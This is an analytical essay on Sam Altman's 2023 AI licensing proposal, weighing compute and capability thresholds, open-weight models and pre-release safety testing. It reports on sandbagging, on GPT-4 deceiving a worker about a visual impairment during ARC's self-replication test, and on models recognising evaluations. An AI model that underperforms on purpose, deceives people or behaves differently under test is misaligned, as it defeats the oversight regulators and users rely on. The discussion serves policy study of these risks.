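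A capability threshold works much better for a licence to release, because by then the authority has a model to examine. The tests still have problems. Heim and Koessler note that a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer a lot, and that failing to find an ability does not prove that it is absent. Developers can choose the tests that suit them. A developer could also make its model do badly on purpose, or a deceptive model could do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. A licensing threshold would make this more tempting for companies, which normally compete for the highest scores, because a low score would let them avoid applying for a licence.

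Testing models for dangerous capabilities was also new. According to Heim and Koessler, the first paper on it appeared in 2023, the year Altman testified. He was probably right that a capability threshold would be more accurate if it worked, but in May 2023 there was hardly an agreed way to measure either of the abilities he had named.

### What a compute threshold misses

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes so quickly that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date.

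Her main evidence is that small models have improved very fast. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. Some of these comparisons may overstate her point, because the number of operations used in training depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a huge amount of text can use as many operations as a large model trained on little. But better data and training methods let developers get more out of each operation, and this is the change Altman had in mind when he told Ossoff that the threshold might have to come down.

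Distillation complicates licensing based on compute. A developer trains a much smaller model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to stay below a threshold. One licensed model could therefore be used to train many capable models that need no licence. The paper adds that fine-tuning, which can also change what a model does, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

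A compute threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses after training to answer questions. A model may reason at length before it replies, or write many answers and pick the best. Some improvements made after pre-training, including these, have raised performance by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but its training compute would still be below a threshold of 10²⁶.

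Thresholds based on training computation leave out the computation a model uses to answer questions, and this has become a bigger problem since 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports a case in which results kept improving as the computation used to answer rose by a factor of 10,000. It concludes that the trend "threatens to break this entire approach", although, according to the paper, a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. Adding this computation to the threshold would be difficult, because whether a model needed a licence would then depend on how customers used it, which the developer cannot know when training begins.

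A regulator who looked only at training compute would have worried more about GPT-4.5 than about GPT-5, which replaced it as OpenAI's flagship. GPT-5's final training run used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch thought that OpenAI had found it quicker to improve the model after pre-training, and expected the drop to be temporary.

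Hooker also shows how easily a badly specified threshold leads to arguments or evasion. Many large models are a "mixture of experts", in which only some of the parameters process any given token. The rules she examined did not specify whether to count all the experts or only the active ones, or how to treat products that pass a request through several models in turn. The US executive order of October 2023 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold without any obvious increase in risk. Another developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data just under half of the training data.

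One of Altman's two reasons for requiring a licence was that models could help create new pathogens. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less training compute than general models. A compute threshold high enough to exempt start-ups would therefore miss nearly all of these tools, while one low enough to include them would also cover a great many laboratories and companies. Altman's capability threshold has a clear advantage here, because it would apply to a small specialised model as readily as to a large general one.

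Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including compute, and look closely at the top 5 to 10 per cent. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income and so moves as incomes do. Her scheme makes sense for deciding which existing models to audit, which is her purpose, but it would not work well for licences. A developer could not know at the start of a training run where the model would rank, and some models would be in the top group even in a year when every model was harmless.

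### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds while accepting much of Hooker's argument. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these links is reliable, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But they argue that a regulator needs some easy way to decide which models to look at first, and that every alternative is worse for that purpose.

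Compute has several advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training, unlike test results. Using less of it to avoid the threshold usually makes the model worse, which discourages cheating. The owner of a data centre can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its training data, which fits OpenAI's suggestion to the NTIA that governments might license companies that provide computing power. Compute also tracks cost, so few small firms could cross a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations by accident. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

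Under one proposal, compute would determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results would determine what safeguards each model needs. The EU already regulates large websites in a similar way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, even though its size does not prove that it is harmful.

Under this approach, Altman's proposal could use both the compute and capability thresholds he offered Ossoff. A developer planning a large enough training run would register it and secure the model against theft. After training, capability tests would determine whether the model needed a licence for release.

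But the argument gives less support to a licence for development. Heim and Koessler say that a crude measure such as compute should trigger only duties that are light and easy to reverse, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Refusing permission to train a model is burdensome and hard to reverse, and at that stage the authority has almost no evidence except compute. By their reasoning, a development licence would need a very high threshold.

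Heim and Koessler also explain more fully than Altman why the threshold would have to change. Altman gave Ossoff a reason to lower it, which was that better algorithms make a given amount of compute go further. Heim and Koessler add reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, or society may get better at dealing with the risks. The amount of machine-learning compute a dollar could buy was also doubling every 2.1 years. Cheaper chips do not make a model of a given size more dangerous, but they bring more and smaller developers above the threshold. Better algorithms also let more developers build powerful models, so they are a reason to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but also to raise it to spare small firms.

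Regulators could account for better algorithms by measuring "effective compute". If matching a new model's performance with GPT-4's methods would have taken four times GPT-4's compute, the new model's effective compute is four times GPT-4's. They would learn more about the model's capabilities from this than from raw compute. Heim and Koessler still advise against it, because the result depends on the test used, is available only after training, and may reveal a company's trade secrets.

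They were less worried than Hooker about improvements after pre-training. They thought these were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scale, and that any weakening of the link between compute and capability would probably be gradual. GPT-5 is some evidence against their view, since pre-training clearly mattered less for it than for earlier flagships. But it did not skip several generations, and a compute threshold that misses some models may still be useful if regulators have other ways to regulate those models.

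### The numbers in later laws

In 2023 Altman left the number open. Governments soon chose their own, though for duties to report and assess risks rather than for licences.

| Rule | Compute line | Main duties above the line | Models announced in 2023 that it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023; revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government about training; report security measures and test results | None known |
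| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; test the model; reduce serious risks; report incidents; protect the model | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra; Inflection-2 on the line |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information; report incidents | None known |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | None known |

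The last column uses Epoch AI's estimates. Inflection-2 is the only borderline case, because its developer, the start-up Inflection AI, reported a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold. Models from before 2023 fall below all these thresholds. The largest training run in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) is for Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold.

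The American threshold is ten times the European one, and GPT-4's estimated compute falls between them. The executive order's threshold was almost five times that estimate, so it applied only to models that did not yet exist. This is close to what Altman told Hirono he wanted. The European threshold covers the best models of 2023 as well as their successors. It is closer to the framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published that September, which used GPT-4 as its example. Hooker found no justification in either text for choosing these thresholds over higher or lower ones.

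The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a capability standard. As Heim and Koessler explain, it is aimed at models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones, and reaching 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model belongs in that group. A developer can try to show that its model does not, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold after considering factors such as its training data and number of users. The capability standard moves as the most advanced models improve, while the compute number is fixed. The Act covers a model that only equals the best existing one, whereas Altman's June formulation would not have required a licence for it if the existing one had been shown to be safe.

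California added a test of company size. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, places some duties on any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places more on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The revenue test keeps the heavier duties away from small companies even when computing becomes cheap. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell could train the most capable model and still avoid the extra duties.

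Over time, more models have crossed each compute threshold. Epoch AI believes the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central estimate of about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could carry out more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. If the threshold were set at GPT-4's level, a licensing office designed for a handful of applicants would soon have more than it could handle.

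Like Altman, lawmakers expected the thresholds to need changing. The executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its threshold regularly, and the European Commission can amend the one in the AI Act. In California, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need changing. Heim and Koessler think even a yearly review is too slow, and recommended that American officials look at the threshold "at least every couple of months".

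## What would have been exempt: start-ups, open models and existing products

Altman and OpenAI wanted lighter rules for models below the licensing threshold, but they described the exemption in three different ways between mid-May and late June 2023. At the May hearing, Altman told Ossoff that a new law should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers, and that less capable models could proceed "with a different framework". According to the official record (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), he told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. But he said of start-ups and open-source projects, "We still need them to comply with things", because even a small model can cause great harm.

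OpenAI's superintelligence post, published six days later, proposes a broader exemption. It says companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which it calls burdensome. It argues that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would "water down" the focus on the dangerous systems, a reason Altman had not given the senators. It does not mention any duties that exempt developers would still have.

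By June the exemption was less definite. In his answers for the record, Altman listed how to make sure that smaller firms "are not unduly burdened with unnecessary regulation" among the "open questions", and he did not offer an answer.

Altman also never said which "things" small developers would have to comply with. The transcript published by Hendrix contains some clues. Altman told Hawley that people should know when they are talking to an AI or looking at something it made, and that some regulation on this would be wise. When Blumenthal suggested scorecards for AI models, Altman supported published test results and independent audits. A small company can label its chatbot cheaply, but an audit costs much more, and the company would not have needed one under the post.

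It is also unclear how high the threshold would be. Quartz noted the same month that nobody could tell which models would escape the regulation Altman had proposed to Congress. The post contrasts exempt models with systems that have "power beyond any technology yet created". Altman had told Ossoff that the ability to help create a new biological agent should be enough to require a licence. A model could have that ability and still be far from superintelligent, so Altman's proposal at the hearing would cover it, but the post's might not.

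### Small companies with powerful models

The exemption Altman proposed depended on what a model could do, not on who made it, though he usually described it as protecting start-ups, open-source developers and independent researchers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have needed a licence, and OpenAI and Google could have released any number of weaker models without one. California, by contrast, later reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

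Most AI start-ups in 2023 built products on other companies' models rather than training large models themselves. Altman told Booker that this was how the technology was reaching a wide public. If one of those models ever needed a licence, its developer would presumably hold it, and the start-ups would not need one. It is less clear who would need a licence if a start-up retrained an exempt model and made it dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues would count a general-purpose model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk, even in one narrow field, so the original developer would have to consider what its customers might do. Altman did not say whether a customer could come to need its own licence.

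Marcus gave the senators a harder example: Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model write code and use the internet with little supervision. An independent developer released it a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT use outside software through plugins. Marcus told Hirono that it frightened him, and that an outside agency should look for cybersecurity problems before anyone releases such a product. Altman's scheme would not have covered Auto-GPT, because it is not a model and has no training compute or capabilities of its own to test, and the OpenAI models it relied on were below the licensing threshold.

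### GPT-4 and ChatGPT

OpenAI's existing products would have been exempt too. According to the superintelligence post, the risks of existing systems "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", and society's likely ways of dealing with them seem appropriate. This agrees with what Altman told Hirono in May and with his June request for licences only for "future generations" of models.

The exemption was convenient for OpenAI, but some evidence supported it. Anderljung and colleagues, most of whom did not work for the company, also wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities that could severely threaten public safety. They added that developers had tested some of them for such abilities.

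Altman's own testimony makes the comparison with other internet technologies harder to accept. When Hawley asked about elections, Altman said that one of his "areas of greatest concern" was the models' ability to manipulate people and to spread disinformation through one-to-one conversation. He was talking about models that already existed or would soon exist, and an American election was due the following year.

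Marcus would have set the threshold by number of users, requiring his FDA-style safety review before a company offered a product to something like 100 million people. ChatGPT would have been among the first products reviewed. Whether it is better to count users or test capabilities depends on the harm. Bad medical advice and false election information do more damage as more people use a model, so counting users makes sense for them. A model that helps design pathogens could cause a disaster with a single user, so it makes more sense to test what that model can do.

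An exemption for existing products would also need a rule about updates. Altman said in his answers for the record that OpenAI tested completely new models extensively and ran only some of those tests on small changes to existing ones. But small changes can add up. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways to get more from a model after its release, including retraining it on specialised data, asking it to reason step by step, and connecting it to tools such as a search engine. A company could use all of these on GPT-4 and still call it GPT-4. Altman did not say how much an exempt model could change before it needed a licence.

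### The same boundary in Brussels and at the White House

OpenAI had already argued that its existing models should not fall under the European Union's strictest rules. In September 2022, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI sent officials a white paper, which TIME published in June 2023. Some officials wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk because customers could put them to high-risk uses. OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although some of its uses might be. The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not automatically class such models as high-risk, and gave their developers separate duties.

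Altman was still worried about the Act in May 2023. Two days after OpenAI published the superintelligence post, he told reporters in London that the company would try to comply, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. One of his concerns was that the law might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

OpenAI made different arguments in Brussels and Washington, but either approach would have let it keep selling its existing general-purpose models without a licence or the full high-risk rules. It told European officials to judge a model by how people use it, which is close to what Montgomery told the Senate on IBM's behalf. Altman told American senators to judge a model by what it can do.

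The voluntary commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made at the White House in July 2023 also partly exempted existing models. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already on the market, and the document named GPT-4 among the existing models. This resembles Altman's June proposal, except that nobody had to show that the existing models were safe.

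The White House commitments also allowed open models. The companies agreed to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models, but could still choose to publish them. Meta signed three days after releasing the weights of its Llama 2 models.

### Open-weight models under a licence

An open-weight model below the threshold would be exempt, like any other model of the same ability. Above the threshold it would need a licence, and Altman did not tell the senators how its developer could keep one.

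Most of a licensee's duties assume that it still controls the model. A company can watch for misuse, block customers and correct faults while a model runs on its own servers, but it cannot do so for copies of the weights that other people hold, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. Revoking the licence would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would not recall the existing ones.

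Two cases in Anderljung and colleagues' paper show how little control a developer has in practice. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 retraining LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT. They took Alpaca offline because of its cost and concerns about safety, but the code and instructions for recreating it stayed online.

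The authority would have to make its whole decision before an open model's release, because the weights could not be withdrawn afterwards. A cautious official would demand much stronger evidence for open weights than for a service that the developer could switch off, and might never be satisfied. A licensing law could therefore prevent the open release of frontier models even if it did not explicitly prohibit it.

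Some supporters of licensing wanted it to restrict the open release of the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted the government to be able to say that sufficiently large and capable models "can't be freely shared around the world".

The authors are more moderate. They call open release "an important public good" because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. But they suggest holding back potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that release is safe. They compare this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The comparison is only partly convincing. A software embargo usually ends within months, when the fix is ready, but nobody can send out a fix for a model that helps people make pathogens.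 The embargo would have to last until society had better defences, which could take many years.

### Howard's case for open models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that rules of this kind would make society less safe. The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Two of the paper's authors, Anderljung and OpenAI's Jade Leung, gave him drafts before publication, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism.

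Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than a computer or a pen. A developer who must guarantee safety can therefore only keep the model private and offer the public a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The developer of an open model could not give the same guarantee, even after training it exactly like an approved closed one, because anybody could retrain it. Howard concludes that the paper's proposals are incompatible with open frontier models.

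He then argues that only a few companies would have the full models, while everyone else, including the governments regulating those companies, would have restricted versions. The companies could study and modify the weights and use them to build better models, so their lead would grow. Other powerful organisations would spend the $100 million or so that he thought a model like GPT-4 cost to train, or would obtain the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft, while ordinary people would be left with the restricted service. If the models were open, he argues, experts in security and biological weapons could use them to find threats and defend against them.

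Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. People who cause harm with a model would be liable for it, as they are with other tools. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He considers this a much smaller job than enforcing a ban on unlicensed training. Volunteers could train a model together over the internet using the chips in their gaming PCs, so he thinks such a ban would eventually require controlling the world's computers.

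Howard has good reason to worry about concentration. Altman himself saw dangers as well as benefits in having so few companies able to train the most advanced models. But Howard's argument is partly inconsistent, because if weights are as easy to steal and copy as he believes, a few companies could not keep the best models to themselves for long. His list of people who would have full access includes anyone who can find stolen weights on the darknet.

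His distinction between development and use also fits open release badly, because publishing a model's weights is neither ordinary development nor use. He writes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But once the weights are published, the developer has no influence over what users do, so a government that wants safeguards on a model has to act before then.

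Anderljung and colleagues made the main counterargument to Howard's essay in a paper published a few days before it. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and far less to run, so many more people could misuse an open frontier model than could build one. Rules about use work reasonably well for hospitals and banks, which regulators can identify and hold to account, but much less well for terrorists and hostile governments. Anderljung and colleagues welcome measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but as an addition to regulating the models.

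The disagreement depends largely on whether a widely available model helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may vary by field. In cybersecurity, Howard could well be right. Anderljung and colleagues accept that AI that finds software flaws could help defenders more, if defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Defenders have a harder task in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

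OpenAI's proposal would have restricted less at first than Howard's essay might suggest. He wrote in July 2023 that the best open models were about as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones, but not as good as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. If GPT-4 did not need a licence, those open models would not have needed one either. The proposal would have restricted open models later, when they became good enough to cross the threshold.

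### How long the delay would last

Altman's exemption for open models seemed safer the further those models were behind the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers often matched or beat a new result within one to two years, even when the original developer had kept the weights private. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind's Gopher, which was not open, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 and seems to have been ready about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about two years. Alpaca, which imitated an existing model, took about three months, though later research found that this kind of imitation does not match the original's abilities.

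By late 2026, the best open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones, and most of them came from China. An American licence could delay an American company's release, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a similar model for Americans to download. If licences were required above a fixed level of capability, licensing American developers might keep a dangerous ability out of open models for only those few months, unless other countries had similar rules.

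Another problem with Altman's June formulation is that an open developer would never need a licence if it always stayed a few months behind closed developers. The threshold would rise each time a closed model was shown to be safe, even if that model was safe only because its developer blocked dangerous requests.

A legislator could close this gap by comparing an open model only with other open models, or by testing it with its safeguards removed. But some open models that Altman wanted to protect would then need a licence, while equally capable closed models would not.

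## Safety tests and independent audits

Altman wanted some capability tests to show whether a model was powerful enough to need a licence, and others to show whether its developer could safely release it. When Senator Kennedy asked him what he would do as king for a day, Altman called first for a licensing agency and then for safety standards based on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. According to the U.S. Senate record, he asked for "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". His example was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

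Altman's last proposed reform was to require independent audits. Outside experts would judge whether a model met the safety thresholds, including "percentages of performance on question X or Y". The agency would presumably rely on their judgement when granting or revoking a licence. Financial audits work in a similar way, with an outside auditor checking a company's accounts against a published standard and a regulator able to act on the result. Altman did not say who would choose or pay the auditors, which matters because a developer that hires its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one.

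In his written testimony, Altman had also called for developers to publish the results of their internal and external tests, a step that was not on the list he gave Kennedy. But the testimony does not mention a pass mark, so on its own it would let a developer publish a finding that a model was dangerous and release the model anyway.

### Before training, before release and after release

The tests Altman described to Kennedy all come just before release. In its February post, OpenAI had also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one, three decisions that each need different evidence.

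Before training, an authority can assess only the developer's previous model, security and plans. Before release, testers can examine the finished model with its safeguards on and off. After release, the authority can see how people use the model, which may include uses no tester thought of.

Altman acknowledged in his testimony that OpenAI cannot anticipate every abuse or failure, and described how the company released models gradually, watched for misuse and adjusted its safeguards. But he did not ask Congress to make any of these practices a condition of the licence. Marcus came closer to proposing such a requirement when he told Kennedy that he wanted an agency to review products before and after release, with "authority to call things back".

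### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hawley asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Marcus had signed the letter, but said he would rather hold back deployment until developers made a good case that their products were safe. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He said the important things were "audits, red teaming safety standards that a model needs to pass before training". In red teaming, experts deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

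Altman may have meant that a developer's current model should pass its tests before the developer trains the next one, in which case a bad result would stop research as well as sales. But he went on to talk about the standards OpenAI had used for *deploying* GPT-4, so he may have misspoken.

Altman objected to a "calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what would happen when the six months ended. But the letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Altman was asking Congress for something similar, so the disagreement was over whether developers should wait while somebody wrote the standards. By his account, waiting would have had little effect on OpenAI, because it was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

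Altman expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop. Tying a pause to evidence rather than a date makes sense, since six months could easily be too long or too short. But under his approach, the developer would both look for the evidence and decide what it meant. An authority could take over that decision only if it had a list of the results that required a developer to stop.

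### What Kennedy received

At the hearing, Altman offered to send "a long other list" of important things to test for. Kennedy followed up with two written questions, asking which evaluations for dangerous capabilities OpenAI used and which tests a model had to pass before release.

In reply to the first question, Altman enclosed the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, and directed Kennedy to its list of twelve safety challenges, which include false statements, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons and economic impacts. These are topics rather than tests. Experts can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but a pass-or-fail test for economic impacts is hard to imagine.

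Altman called his answer to the second question a "snapshot" of a process that OpenAI was constantly refining. The internal safety board that examined its most novel models could order further technical and social analysis. OpenAI "sometimes" set numerical targets, such as the percentage of outputs in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it relied on judgement, and asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

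Kennedy therefore got a description of how OpenAI made decisions, but no general pass mark that an outside auditor could have applied. Two experts could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether OpenAI's understanding had converged.

The numbers in Altman's testimony would not have filled the gap. He told the Senate that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure measures a safeguard, whereas Kennedy had asked about dangerous capabilities. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen but usually refuses is very different from one that lacks the ability.

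Nobody else had a complete list either. Altman wrote that standardised tests were still a subject of research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But in his answer to Kennedy in May, he had given the impression that the tests already existed and Congress only needed to make them compulsory.

### The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4

OpenAI had arranged for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit that studies AI safety, to test for the ability Altman used as his example. ARC's evaluation team later became METR, a separate nonprofit.

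The System Card describes how ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down if it had a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model service. The researchers also tried smaller tasks that the system might need to do, such as setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online. In the best-known episode, the model pretended to have a visual impairment to persuade a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

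ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC had access only to early versions, not the one that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, and weaknesses in these areas had helped to limit the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. According to the System Card, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

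OpenAI thus released GPT-4 without a finished version of the test that Altman later gave as an example of what a model should "have to pass". In his written testimony, he called the evaluation "preliminary" and said that OpenAI was exploring further outside checks. He was less careful in his spoken opening, saying that before releasing any new system OpenAI engages outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. ARC's work was a useful experiment, but it was not an audit in the sense he described to Kennedy, because ARC had no agreed standard to check the model against.

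### What a pass-or-fail test needs

A regulator would have to define "self-replicate" before making ARC's experiment a condition for a licence. The term could mean that a model copies some files when told to, which ordinary software can do. It could also mean that a model steals its own weights, rents the specialised chips it needs, pays for them and hides from anyone trying to shut it down. A test for copying files would fail harmless models, but a test that failed only models able to do all of the latter alone might pass one that needed a criminal's help with a single step.

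The regulator also needs a measure that predicts what would happen outside the test. Testers can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it survives, so they break the threat into smaller tasks and assume that a model that fails these would fail at the whole. That assumption is reasonable if the tasks include the hardest steps, but less so if testers choose tasks mainly because they are easy to score.

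The threshold is harder to set than Altman's "percentages of performance" suggests. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in only one attempt out of a hundred. A score of 1 per cent looks low, but if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or nearly two in three. A model can make a hundred attempts quickly and cheaply, so the threshold for some tasks would have to be far below 1 per cent. Low rates are also expensive to prove. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

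Finally, testers have to try hard enough at elicitation, the researchers' term for bringing out what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because the tester asked badly or did not give it the right tools. A criminal with stolen weights could fine-tune the refusals away, so a licence test should do the same. By this standard, ARC's test was too weak to support a pass. A regulator would have to set a minimum level of effort, or a developer could pass by hiring testers who didn't try hard.

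### OpenAI's own pass marks

OpenAI attempted these four tasks itself in its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, seven months after the hearing. The framework rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below. It would repeat the tests each time effective compute more than doubled, and would also test versions without safeguards that had been fine-tuned for misuse.

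This is much closer to what Kennedy had asked for. It may also explain what Altman meant by "before training", since a bad enough score would stop OpenAI from developing a model further. OpenAI also promised in the framework that qualified independent third parties would audit the evaluations.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. The new version sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" threshold in biology if it could give people with only basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing the model. At the "critical" threshold, it also needs them during development.

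The new version defines the biological threat well but leaves out other abilities that Altman mentioned to the senators. Persuasion, which he suggested to Ossoff as grounds for requiring a licence, no longer has a threshold. Self-replication, his example for Kennedy, became a "research category", which means OpenAI studies it but has not set a level that would delay a release. The 2025 version also weakened the promise of audits, providing for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible.

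Even when a threshold is well defined, tests may not show clearly whether a model has reached it. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "high" threshold in biology, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company can do this easily because it answers only to itself, but a regulator that refused a licence on such evidence might have to defend the decision in court.

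Under either version, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, subject to oversight by the board. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. A licensing authority would not let a developer lower its own safety requirements because a competitor had broken the rules. Under California's SB 53, large developers can now be fined for breaking the frameworks they publish, but they still write those frameworks and can change them.

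### Models that recognise a test

Altman's proposal assumed that a model would behave in a test much as it would afterwards, which was no longer safe to assume by 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the main limitations of testing only a finished model. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had also studied the problem with OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), their joint work demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

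Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 American officials revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and European regulators later added road tests. A language model can learn from its training what tests look like, without anyone programming it to cheat. If it flags a possible test, that does not prove it is hiding anything.

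The problem is worse for tests of what a model would do than for tests of what it can do. When testers check whether a model can design a pathogen, its suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it leads the model to do badly on purpose. But if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, testers learn very little about whether it would deceive its users. Altman's example involves both ability and behaviour, since a model escapes only if it is able to and tries to.

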